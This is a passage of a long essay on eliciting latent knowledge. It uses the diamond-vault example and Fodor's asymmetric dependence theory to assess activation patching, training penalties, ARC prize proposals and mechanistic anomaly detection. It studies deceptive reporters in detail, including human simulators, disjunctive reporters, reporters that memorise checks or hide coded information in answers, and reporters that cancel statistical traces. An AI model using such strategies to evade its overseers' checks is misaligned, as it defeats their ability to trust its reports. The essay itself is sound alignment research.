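The predictor does have an advantage over the reporter: it is trained on camera footage rather than human labels, so its data can include tampering that nobody noticed. If a recording of the diamond ends after an hour and the camera then shows an empty pedestal, a predictor that had kept track of the missing diamond would forecast this better than one that hadn't. Training can therefore reward the predictor for distinguishing diamonds from recordings, as long as the difference eventually shows on camera.

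Sometimes the footage never shows whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a plan permanently connects a recording to the cable. The predictor has to take account of the recording to forecast the footage, but what is on the pedestal no longer affects anything the camera shows. By the informal criterion, judged on this scene alone, the predictor knows about the tampering but need not know whether the diamond is still there. It might still keep track of the diamond because it learned to follow objects in scenes where they affected the footage, but the loss in this scene would not reward it for doing so.

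The owner could still reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking whether the video shows what is actually happening, and a "no" would make the evaluators suspicious even if they could not understand the trick. The criterion supports an answer to this question better than one about the diamond, because forecasting a doctored video depends on the doctoring. If the predictor had stopped tracking the diamond, a direct translator would have nothing to translate when the owner asked where it was, and the honest answer would be that the system does not know.

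## Can the condition be checked on a real network?

So far we have assumed that we know which laws depend on which. With a trained network, engineers would have to find out by breaking one law and seeing which others still hold. They would face a practical version of one of the oldest objections to Fodor, which concerns where these dependencies come from.

### The charge of circularity

Foxes seen in poor light sometimes cause "dog", and on Fodor's theory they do so only because dogs do. Critics ask what could make that true. The symbol is an event in the brain, such as the firing of certain neurons, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many natural causes should be able to produce such an event independently of dogs. Fodor wanted to explain meaning by the dependence, so he can't explain the dependence by saying that "dog" means *dog*, another symbol means *fox*, and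 people associate foxes with dogs. The encyclopedia lists versions of the objection from several critics, including Seager, in *Fodor's Theory of Content* (1993), Adams and Aizawa (1994), Wallis (1995) and Gibson (1996).

The theory is easy to make circular by accident. In Uslu's summary, a Y can cause "X" only if there is an independent *semantic* relation between Xs and "X". A theory that required this would assume what it was supposed to explain. Fodor's first clause requires only a causal law connecting Xs to "X".

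Fodor's answer to the critics begins with language. According to Lancaster University's notes, he argued that asymmetric dependencies among linguistic practices might explain how "slab" can mean *slab* when there is no slab about. A builder can shout for a slab that has not yet arrived because slabs already have that name, and they would have it even if nobody shouted. But such practices involve intentions, so they do not explain how the dependence arises among symbols in the brain. For those symbols, the defence has to separate the dependence from whatever produces it. Fodor's condition mentions only laws and the relations between them, and if these hold, the symbol has its content whatever brought them about. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* denies that he may consider only hypothetical cases in which the laws are related in this way. If he may, he does not have to explain why they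 would be.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the *definition* is circular, but it does not remove the suspicion that only meaning would produce the pattern. A shared mechanism could produce part of the pattern without meaning, because a brain that stopped responding to a doglike look would stop responding to both foxes and dogs. But each response would then depend on the other, as happened with the altered reporter, so the asymmetry still needs an explanation.

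Fish (2000), in *Asymmetry in Action*, considers this perhaps the most significant objection to the theory. He thinks that it seems intractable because Fodor tried to solve every problem of a naturalistic theory at once, and that asymmetric dependence might do better if its targets were chosen more carefully. Engineers have a much narrower target than Fodor because they do not need to explain how anything comes to have a meaning, so they can use words such as "diamond" and "means" freely. If they find a one-way dependence in a network, they can also examine the connections that produce it.

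### Finding the diamond inside the predictor

To break the law that diamonds cause "yes" inside the model, engineers would have to disable the states that represent the diamond and leave the rest alone, so they would already need to know which states those are. Finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to human concepts is called *ontology identification*. Christiano and colleagues call it a crucial sub-problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and much of their research at the time focused on it.

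Christiano and colleagues' example predictor has one variable for each point in space. Suppose it divides the vault into a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points. It represents the diamond as being in the vault when at least one of the 1,000 variables has the value "diamond", so the representation depends on all of them rather than on any single one. If engineers disabled only the variables for the pedestal, the law would fail for a diamond on the pedestal but still hold for one that had rolled onto the floor. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be messier. A predictor might rely on simple shortcuts or use different models in different situations, in which case different states might stand for the diamond in good light and in the dark.

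Engineers could look for states that vary with the diamond. They would collect scenes in which people know whether it is there, then find the activations (the numbers that the network computes along the way) that differ between the two groups. But in the scenes that people can label with confidence, states that track the video would pass this search as easily as states that track the diamond. The ambiguity that left two reporters equally well supported thus returns in the search for the states needed to tell them apart. (Probing experiments, which train a small classifier to read facts from activations, have to deal with it too.)

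This circle is less serious than the one Fodor's critics describe, because engineers can start with a guess and correct it. But they need some observation that could show the guess is wrong.

### Electrodes and activations set by hand

Adams and Aizawa's electrodes could produce the brain event "dog" whether or not dogs did. An engineer can intervene on a network in the same way without surgery, because every activation is a number in a computer's memory and can be replaced with another. Setting certain numbers in the reporter's last layer will produce "yes" whether or not diamonds do. The law connecting those numbers to "yes" does not depend on the law connecting diamonds to "yes", so by the second clause of Fodor's condition, "yes" does not mean that the diamond is in the vault. The same would be true of every answer from every network, honest or not.

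Rival theories can exclude electrodes more easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory based on normal conditions can exclude them because a head full of electrodes is not in a normal condition, and a theory based on functions can exclude them because responding to electrodes is not what the neurons are for. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) covers only symbols for natural kinds, such as dogs or water. Under this theory, such a symbol means the kind whose members trigger it most reliably when the thinker meets them. Only encounters that have actually happened count, which excludes electrodes for most people, since they never have them in their brains.

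Fodor rejected the appeal to normal conditions, and functions usually depend on history, which his condition ignores. He could use Rupert's restriction, since the encyclopedia's version of the second clause covers only things that *actually* cause the symbol. This would exclude typed activations, because nobody types them into the vault's network in ordinary use and engineers can run their experiments on a copy. But the restriction excludes too much, because it would also rule out undetectable tampering until the first recording succeeded, and D would win by default.

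A better reason for setting the typed numbers aside is that they bypass the camera input, through which diamonds and recordings both affect the network. We can describe this difference in terms of wiring, without mentioning meaning, so Fodor could accept it. The answers that the excluded causes produce would still be true or false. If a thief took the diamond, broke into the computer and forced a "yes", the causes that act through the camera would still determine what "yes" meant. If it meant that the diamond was there, the forced answer would be false, which is the verdict the owner wants.

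For this purpose the predictor and the reporter have to count as one system, because the vector the reporter reads is an internal state of the pair but an input to the reporter considered by itself. The boundary between inputs and internal states is also somewhat arbitrary. An engineer could type the same activations into the network's first layer that a recording in the cable would produce. Under the condition, the recording would count as a rival cause and the typing would not, even though their effects would be identical.

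Engineers can still use typed activations as tools even if these are set aside as causes of "yes". Similarly, an electrician can cut a wire to find out which lamp it feeds without concluding that wire cutters are what normally make the lamp go out.

### Swapping activations between scenes

Networks allow experiments that no one can do on a brain. Engineers can record every activation, rerun exactly the same scene, and change one number while the rest of the network operates as usual. In *activation patching*, a common form of this, they save some of the network's activations from one scene and insert them in place of the corresponding ones while the network processes another. If the answer changes, the inserted activations affected it.

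Suppose the reporter reads a vector of just two numbers. The first, d, is 1 if the predictor represents the diamond as being in the vault and 0 otherwise. The second, v, is 1 if the forecast video shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. The engineers take two scenes without tampering, one with the diamond safe (d and v are both 1) and one with the diamond gone (both are 0). They then copy numbers from the first scene's vector into the second's.

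| What the engineers copy | d | v | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Only d | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Only v | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Copying only v puts the reporter in the state it would be in if the diamond were gone and a recording were playing. Human labellers cannot supply that case, but a patch creates it from two scenes they can label easily.

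The result depends on where the engineers make the change. The predictor works out what is happening before it forecasts the video, so if they set d to 1 at that earlier stage, the forecast will also show a diamond and both reporters will answer "yes". They have to copy a number after the forecast is complete to separate the reporters. With patching, the engineers can therefore break the diamond law at any link, as in the earlier tests with the filter and the altered reporter, but this does not show which link Fodor's condition requires them to break.

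*Causal abstraction* extends the method from single swaps to a comparison with a whole algorithm. Engineers write down a simple procedure that they think the network follows, such as "work out whether the diamond is in the vault, then report it". They also propose which activations in the network correspond to each step. They then make corresponding swaps in the procedure and the network. The proportion of swaps for which the two give the same answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. If it is 100% across all permitted swaps, the procedure counts as an abstraction of the network.

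Either scene can supply a value and either can receive it, so there are four possible swaps. When the engineers match the first step of the honest procedure to d, the direct translator agrees with the procedure in all four swaps. The human simulator agrees only in the two trivial swaps, where the same scene supplies and receives the value, so its accuracy is 50%.

But suppose the engineers mistake v for d and swap v, believing it is the predictor's record of the diamond. The human simulator now agrees with the honest procedure in all four swaps, while the direct translator agrees in only two and looks dishonest. Nothing in the original scenes reveals the mistake, because d and v are equal in each. The swaps are exact and anyone can repeat them, but what they show about honesty depends on a label the engineers had to supply.

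### How many explanations fit one network?

The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern training on behaviour alone, so engineers might hope to avoid them by looking inside the network. Two papers from 2025 examine whether doing so leads to a single explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check the candidate explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could compute this function on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might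 run. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A reporter likewise has to answer many questions, but that may not rule out a human simulator, which can answer all of them from the same video.

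Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that larger models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict what the network will do and help people control it. By that standard, many of the duplicate explanations in the vault example would be harmless. The owner doesn't need to know which neurons record the diamond's position, as long as every surviving explanation predicts the same answer when the diamond is gone and a recording plays. But if two explanations disagree over whether the reporter uses d or v, they predict different answers, and the owner needs to choose between them.

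The other paper proves a more sweeping result. Most studies of causal abstraction use linear maps, which assume that a network stores each piece of information along particular directions in the space of its activations. The definition does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network, given five assumptions:

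1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

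The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input produces distinct activations, a powerful enough map can use them to look up what the algorithm *would* have computed, even if the network never computed it. The third assumption guarantees that after each swap the map can find activations that give the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting.

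In the vault example, the human simulator satisfies the fifth assumption even though it is the wrong reporter, because it gives the same answers as the honest procedure on the training scenes. It also receives the same opening video and actions as the predictor, so it need not lose any information about the input. If the remaining assumptions hold as well, some map makes the human simulator a perfect implementation of "work out whether the diamond is in the vault, then report it", but the map itself would be calculating where the diamond is. This application is an inference from the theorem. It fails if the inputs include a scene where the diamond is gone and a recording plays, because the simulator and the honest procedure then give different answers.

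Powerful maps also succeeded in practice, even where the fifth assumption was false. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family and a task about names. If a sentence mentions Juana and Kristi and says that Kristi gave something to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". With non-linear maps, even models with random weights, which had learned nothing, agreed perfectly with an algorithm for the task. The largest model began to manage the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect agreement at every step, including the earlier ones.

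Some results suggested what might constrain such maps. Agreement was low when the test used names absent from the map's training data. The success of linear maps also followed the model's real ability more closely, although Sutter and colleagues could not formally explain why this should favour them, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Other researchers have found concepts that networks appear to store non-linearly, so a search limited to linear maps could miss the network's representation of the diamond.

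Engineers checking a reporter would do well to start with linear maps and test them on new scenes. This assumes something about how the predictor stores information, and Fodor's condition does not help with that assumption. New scenes alone do not solve the labelling problem. A map that fails to distinguish d from v will pass tests with new lighting, a new room or a new thief, as long as none of the tests includes undetectable tampering.

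A patch can also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Méloux and colleagues report a dispute in which Makelov and others warned that interventions may activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control. In the vault, the combination of d = 0 and v = 1 never occurred during the reporter's training. The reporter's answer to the patch is good evidence only if real tampering would put it in much the same state, and the engineers cannot confirm that without examples of real tampering for comparison.

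### Tampering that somebody stages

Researchers could stage some cases of tampering with the help of an accomplice, such as one who secretly removes the diamond and doctors the camera. They could then check the reporter's answer against what the accomplice knows, which seems to require no map of the predictor. This test still covers only tricks that people can think of, but researchers can also use staged cases for more than testing a single answer.

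Suppose the engineers stage two scenes with identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. Activations that track only the video will be the same in both, so the predictor's record of the diamond must be among the activations that differ. Engineers who had mistaken v for d would discover their error. The human simulator also answers "yes" to both scenes, while the honest procedure answers "no" to the one where the diamond is gone. This removes the agreement that allowed a map to present the simulator as honest.

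The check works only if the predictor can detect the trick. If an accomplice carries off the diamond where no camera can see, the predictor may be fooled too, and an honest reporter will repeat its mistake. So either the vault's own actions should carry out the trick, or the trick should leave traces in the footage that people overlook. The two scenes will also differ in more than whether the diamond is there. If a mechanical arm removed it, some activations will record the arm's movement rather than the loss, and engineers would need several tricks that work in different ways to tell the two kinds apart.

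A failure in such a test is more informative than a success. If other evidence shows that the predictor has kept track of the missing diamond and the reporter still answers "yes", the reporter is not the direct translator. A correct "no" is weaker evidence, because the reporter might be simulating a person who knows about the trick, such as whoever devised it. A simulator of the best-informed person could pass every staged test and still answer "yes" to a trick that nobody has thought of. Fodor's second clause is similarly easier to refute than to establish. It covers *everything* that causes "yes", so one independent cause would refute it, but no list of staged tricks can establish it.

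Engineers could combine the methods by using staged tricks to locate the record of the diamond, then reading or patching that record in scenes that nobody staged. This would work if the predictor records a missing diamond in the same way however it went missing. The maps that failed on new names suggest that it might not. But if a linear map based on ten kinds of tampering also worked on an eleventh, that would be some evidence that the predictor has a single record of the diamond. The evidence would be weakest for tricks unlike any of the eleven, which are the kind that a powerful AI's search might find.

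## Can training reward the right kind of dependence?

Staged tricks and patched activations can test a reporter only after training has produced it. Developers would rather make training itself favour the direct translator. The labels cannot do this, because the human simulator matches them equally well. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *regulariser*, a penalty based on how a reporter works and not only on what it answers. Training then minimises the reporter's errors plus the penalty, so between two reporters that make no errors, it should favour the one with the lower penalty.

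The simplest penalties are for size and computing time, but they may not favour a direct translator over a human simulator when the predictor is very large. The translator only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor's model, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, a person's model of the world stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translation may get longer. If the predictor reasons about atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room?" could take an enormous amount of translating. Most of the counterexamples that follow therefore assume a predictor so large that simulating a person incurs a smaller penalty than translating. Under that assumption, a penalty can favour the translator only if it concerns what the answers depend on. Fodor's condition also concerns dependence, but the comparisons with it here are inferences,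 not claims by AI researchers.

### A penalty for late information

The predictor first computes what happens in the vault, then uses that to generate the forecast video. The direct translator needs only the events, while the human simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting each reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalizing it for all the computation that produced them. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without penalty.

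In their example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft will happen. The human simulator needs more computation because a person's verdict depends on whether a rip ever shows, so it has to wait for the whole forecast.

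The counterexample is a *disjunctive reporter*, which answers "yes" as soon as it can establish that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* a human will believe that it is, without waiting for the end of the video. Anything that establishes one of these establishes the disjunction, so this reporter never needs more information for a "yes" than the translator does. For a "no", it can use the translator's rule. With a very large predictor, even a small chance of stopping early justifies a long search for a reason to stop.

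Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor may not yet be able to predict whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that no human will believe there was one. The disjunctive reporter then answers "yes".

An example with invented timings shows how training could favour such a reporter. Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order, and the owner asks whether the diamond will still be there after the robber's visit. The robber arrives at minute 5, and the predictor can already infer that this robber steals only when nobody will notice. In a training case, the robber finds no way to fool the camera and leaves at minute 20. In a later case, the robber tampers with the camera at minute 10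 and takes the diamond at minute 20.

At minute 5 the predictor cannot predict whether the diamond will stay. But if the robber leaves it, D is true, and if the robber takes it, the video will show a diamond, so V is true. "D or V" is therefore certain while D is still uncertain.

| Reporter | Events it needs | Answer in the training case (diamond safe) | Answer in the later case (diamond gone) |
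|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive reporter | first 5 minutes | yes | **yes** |
| Direct translator | first 20 minutes | yes | no |
| Human simulator | all 60 minutes | yes | **yes** |

The training case involves no tampering, and its label is correct. All three reporters match the label, but the penalty favours the disjunctive one. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could be faster still if it answered "yes" once it was clear that no human would become very confident that the diamond was gone. Training includes only cases where people are confident, so a reporter following this rule would make no errors in training.

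In the three-statement model, V is true whenever D is, so "D or V" is true in the same rows as V. This rule for "yes" therefore has the same truth table as the human simulator's, and the two differ in how the reporter arrives at the answer.

This rule is disjunctive in the philosophers' sense, but the "or" may also be part of the disjunctive reporter's mechanism, as two separate tests that can each produce "yes". *Horse or cow on a dark night*, by contrast, is a rival interpretation of a single response to a horse-like look. If engineers disabled the reporter's test for the diamond and a filter hid diamonds from the camera, recordings would still cause "yes" through the test for belief. The law about tampering would therefore not depend on the law about diamonds, so by Fodor's condition this "yes" does not mean that the diamond is in the vault.

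Christiano and colleagues also hope to search for a translator that scores well when combined with known shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. They would need penalties strong enough to force a bad reporter to include a translator, which they consider plausible but less likely than not. They would also need a way to find the shortcuts, since developers will not know in advance which ones work.

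Other researchers proposed variations on this penalty when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. ARC received 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes the main ones with their counterexamples. Some proposals limited the number of activations a reporter could use. If the reporter can choose different activations in each case, the disjunctive counterexample still applies. If the set is fixed, an honest reporter might not have the activations it needs, since a predictor could keep a list of statements in some internal language and store the same fact in a different place each time. If the set is chosen at random, any set large enough for translation might also be large enough for simulation.

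### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In a predictor that used those variables for something else, the check would produce nonsense. The human simulator needs only the variables that store the videos, so it works with any predictor that stores them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with. A reporter counts as working with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a human given the forecasts.

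They justify the penalty by compression. If describing the predictor takes 1,000 bits and only eight predictors work with a given reporter, anyone who has the reporter needs only three more bits to specify which of the eight it is. The long dictionary that translation requires would then also provide most of a description of the predictor.

Counting all the predictors is impossible, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simple alternative that fits the reporter. The search has to exclude trivial alternatives, such as a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, because almost any reporter seems plausible when paired with such a predictor.

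The counterexample is a human simulator with a memorised description of the intended predictor. Before each answer, it checks a randomly chosen detail of the predictor it is given against the description, and if they differ, it gives a nonsensical answer. It therefore works with only one predictor and avoids the penalty, while needing only a few extra steps.

A large predictor can have a short description, as when it tracks a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Memorising it may therefore not take much information. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this completely settled, because a good predictor must also represent how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start. That includes all its information about human psychology, which is hard to describe briefly.

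Two entrants in the prize competition tried to repair the proposal by also penalising reporters that could easily be changed into ones that work with many predictors. This would penalise a human simulator with a removable check. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simulator could be scrambled, as programmers obfuscate code, until removing the check was as hard as building a new simulator from scratch.

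Altering the 38th variable can ruin the checking reporter's answers, so the reporter depends on the predictor's inner states, but that dependence has nothing to do with the diamond. Similarly, if a thermometer had a lock that blanked the display unless the right key was in it, its readings would depend on the key without being about the key. Fodor's condition at least concerns which cause the others depend on, whereas this penalty measures only how specific the dependence is.

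### Answers that change with the predictor's state

When two scenes have identical videos but the diamond is safe in only one, the translator answers differently for each scene, while the human simulator gives the same answers for both. Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, or whose answers are hard to predict.

A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, the arbitrary starting number from which a computer generates random choices. It would work out which situations a human would consider possible after watching the video, then use the state to pick one. If the video showed a closed box that a person would think equally likely to be full or empty, the reporter could answer "full" when some number in the vector is even and "empty" when it is odd. Its answers would change with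 the predictor's state as much as an honest reporter's, but would carry no information about whether the box was full.

A stronger proposal was to reward answers that are useful to another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's activations. Random-looking answers would be little help to an AI with limited computing power. But a reporter could hide information about the activations in its choice of words. If developers allowed only a few fixed answers, the reporter could still exploit questions that people cannot check, as the random-seed reporter does with the box. The Alignment Research Center's extreme example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter's answers to such questions could be a code that gives the other AI more information than the truth would.

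Developers could try to prevent this with consistency checks, which make it harder for a reporter to invent each answer independently of the others. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to some proposals of this kind because defeating them required the further pessimistic assumption that hiding information in a consistent story takes little computation. Tampering makes this assumption more plausible because the video then leaves many facts undetermined.

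### Changing one answer and checking the rest

The proposal closest to breaking a law came from Abram Demski, who won a prize for it. It uses the reporter itself to specify a change inside the predictor:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene and chooses a different answer to one question, such as "the diamond is in the robber's bag".
2. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
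3. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
4. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers make sense together.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should make the predictor represent the diamond as being in the bag. The reporter's later answers should describe an empty pedestal and a robber who leaves with the diamond.

The counterexample is a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the *signal*. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is in the bag", and answers as a person would if told to suppose this. Writing a short message into the signal takes a much smaller change than moving the diamond in the predictor's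 model of the room, so the procedure selects the smaller change. The later answers then make sense because a simulated human has made them up to fit the message.

Fodor's theory has a similar weakness, since it needs a measure of nearness between worlds that does not assume what the symbol means. Demski's proposal has an exact measure, the size of the change to the predictor's state, but the smallest change is not the one that concerns diamonds. The reporter can also influence which change is smallest because it is trained using this test, whereas no one designed the walker's brain to pass Fodor's test.

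### Consistency and the reasons for it

A human simulator's answers always look reasonable when judged one at a time, so Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing them across many inputs. Two plans might lead to nearly the same events, with obvious tampering in one and hidden tampering in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it for themselves would arouse suspicion.

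Sam Marks, another prize winner, proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. A robber might raise a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then a safe diamond, although almost nothing about the event has changed. But a small change in the event is hard to define. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change to its state but a large change in what it represents.

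A human simulator can also leave a statistical trace. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. The vault stops the robber in 1% of cases, and in another 1% it tampers with the sensors so that everything looks normal. Some plans have a feature X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations. X raises the chance of tampering to 49%, and the predictor's forecasts reflect this. People can see X but think it makes no difference.

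With X, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees this on camera will think that either the vault stopped the robber or tampering occurred, and will consider the two equally likely. If the human simulator's answers follow those odds, it reports a safe diamond in about 25% of the cases with X and tampering in another 25%, but both together in less than 1%. Unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of the cases with X, a safe diamond in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. Penalising negative correlation between the two reports would therefore favour the translator.

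A dishonest reporter could respond by searching for such correlations and adjusting its answers to cancel them. It would need to know where human expectations go wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough to reveal the errors. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human's model, running that double-sized model repeatedly would still take relatively little computation.

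Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they say this argument is far from conclusive. Consistency checks work somewhat like questioning suspects separately, because an answer about one input has to fit answers about others that the reporter cannot predict. With enough inputs, telling the truth might be the easiest way for the reporter to keep its answers consistent.

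After considering whether the answers are consistent, the paper examines why in an appendix. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A translator might meet this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for "diamond at ten minutes", another for "diamond at eleven minutes" and a strong connection between them. A human simulator meets it by searching for an account of the video that a person would find coherent. If developers could trace these reasons, they could prefer the simpler one, or prefer consistency that comes from the predictor rather than the reporter.

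They could also ask how surprising the consistency would be if the reporter had not correctly matched the predictor's concepts to human ones. Consistency is good evidence of a correct match when nothing else explains it, but poor evidence when the reporter contains machinery for producing coherent stories, just as a witness's coherent story is less convincing once we know the witness had help preparing it.

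In 2021 this was probably the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues, though they called it "pretty vague" and had no good definition of a reason. It addresses what produces the dependence, which Fodor's condition leaves open. Developers need to know this because a counterfeit reporter can reproduce a pattern of dependence by unwelcome means.

### Detecting an unusual reason

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed the idea of reasons into *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which does not need an honest reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the same vault and aims to separate forecasts in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. Engineers would first take a set of cases without tampering and find an explanation of why the forecasts show a diamond. For each new plan, they would test whether the same explanation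 accounts for the forecast, and flag the plan if it does not.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives a more general definition of a mechanistic anomaly. If a model has a low average loss on some set of inputs for a certain reason, a new input is a mechanistic anomaly when the model also has a low loss on it, but for a different reason.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the idea with a small circuit that takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. When it outputs 1, this is usually because *b* is at least as large as the other two, but it can also be because *a* and *c* are equal. One such circuit checks whether the larger of *a* and *b* equals the larger of *b* and *c*. Given 3, 7 and 5, it compares 7 with 7 and outputs 1 for the usual reason. Given 6, 2 and 6, it compares 6 with 6 and outputs 1 for the other reason. The output alone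 does not show which reason applied, just as a picture of a diamond does not show whether D or T produced it.

The method takes advantage of a weakness in the training data, which is that the labelled cases never include undetectable tampering. Every convincing video in them therefore comes from a real diamond, so the usual explanation for such a video should involve one. The engineers do not need an example of such tampering, and nobody has to understand the explanation, as long as a computer can test whether it applies.

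But the explanation has to go back further than the video. If engineers ask only why the human simulator answers "yes", a complete answer might be that the forecast video shows a diamond, which is equally true when the video is a recording. They also have to explain why the video shows a diamond, and that requires looking at how the predictor models events in the vault. Even then, a good replica would reflect light into the camera much as the diamond does, so a detector might miss the substitution unless the predictor treats the two objects differently.

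Researchers also need a way to compare reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which measure how far a model's results on two inputs depend on the same parameters. The method treats a new input as anomalous if it shares little with a *trusted set* of ordinary inputs. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms. Current methods can show which features are active but not which mechanisms, and two forecasts might use the same features in different ways. Experimental results are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks.

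Anomaly detection now has a smaller place in the plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional ingredient, a tool for telling whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". In June 2026, ARC's home page described its current work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks. A detector would compare such explanations, so the research could still contribute to anomaly detection even if that is no longer its main purpose.

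### Normal conditions in a new role

The trusted set resembles Stampe's appeal to normal conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, foxes in a fog do not count towards the meaning of "dog", because people do not confuse the two animals under normal viewing conditions. In the vault, cases without tampering would be the normal conditions, and a recording in the cable would be like the fog.

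Fodor objected that a symbol might mean one thing under normal conditions and another outside them. "Yes" could then mean D during training and *D or T* afterwards. This is a serious objection to a theory of content, because the theory is supposed to explain why the later answer is false.

An anomaly detector does not have to explain that. It only has to detect that conditions have changed, whatever "yes" means under the new ones, and the owner can then reject the plan. The idea of normal conditions is therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for explaining meaning. However, an alarm does not show whether the diamond is gone. If the vault stops a robber with a trapdoor it has never used before, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, and a detector might flag the plan. An owner who rejected every flagged plan would lose many of the clever defences that made a powerful AI worth having.

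Another of Fodor's objections is harder to avoid. If we describe normal conditions so strictly that only dogs cause "dog", the symbol might mean *dog in good light at close range*. The engineers must similarly choose how much detail to put in the usual reason. If the explanation includes a particular lamp and camera angle, every change of lighting is an anomaly, but if it includes only that something made the camera show a diamond, a recording is normal too. A useful explanation includes the diamond but not the lamp.

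Unlike Stampe, the engineers can mention meaning, so they can say that they care about the diamond. But to put that into the explanation, they have to find the predictor's record of the diamond, which is the problem of ontology identification again. Otherwise, they have to hope that the best short explanation of the training cases will have the right amount of detail without help. It does in the three-number circuit, because "*b* is the largest" is both short and false of the unusual case. Nobody has shown that an explanation of a large predictor's forecasts would separate the unusual cases from the rest as clearly.

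### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem for perfect labels assumes that training does not favour any one reporter among those with perfect scores. A penalty on the reporter's internal workings can change this. In the robber example, the human simulator and the translator both match the label in training, but the simulator needs sixty minutes of events and the translator needs twenty. If training reliably minimises the sum of label error and penalty, it will select the translator. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that developers would need information beyond behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

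A method that the theorem does not apply to may still produce a dishonest reporter. The theorem shows that a method which favors neither the translator nor the disjunctive reporter leaves a risk of dishonesty, but it does not show that favoring one of them always reduces that risk. The penalty on downstream information increases the risk because it favors the disjunctive reporter, which needs only five minutes of events.

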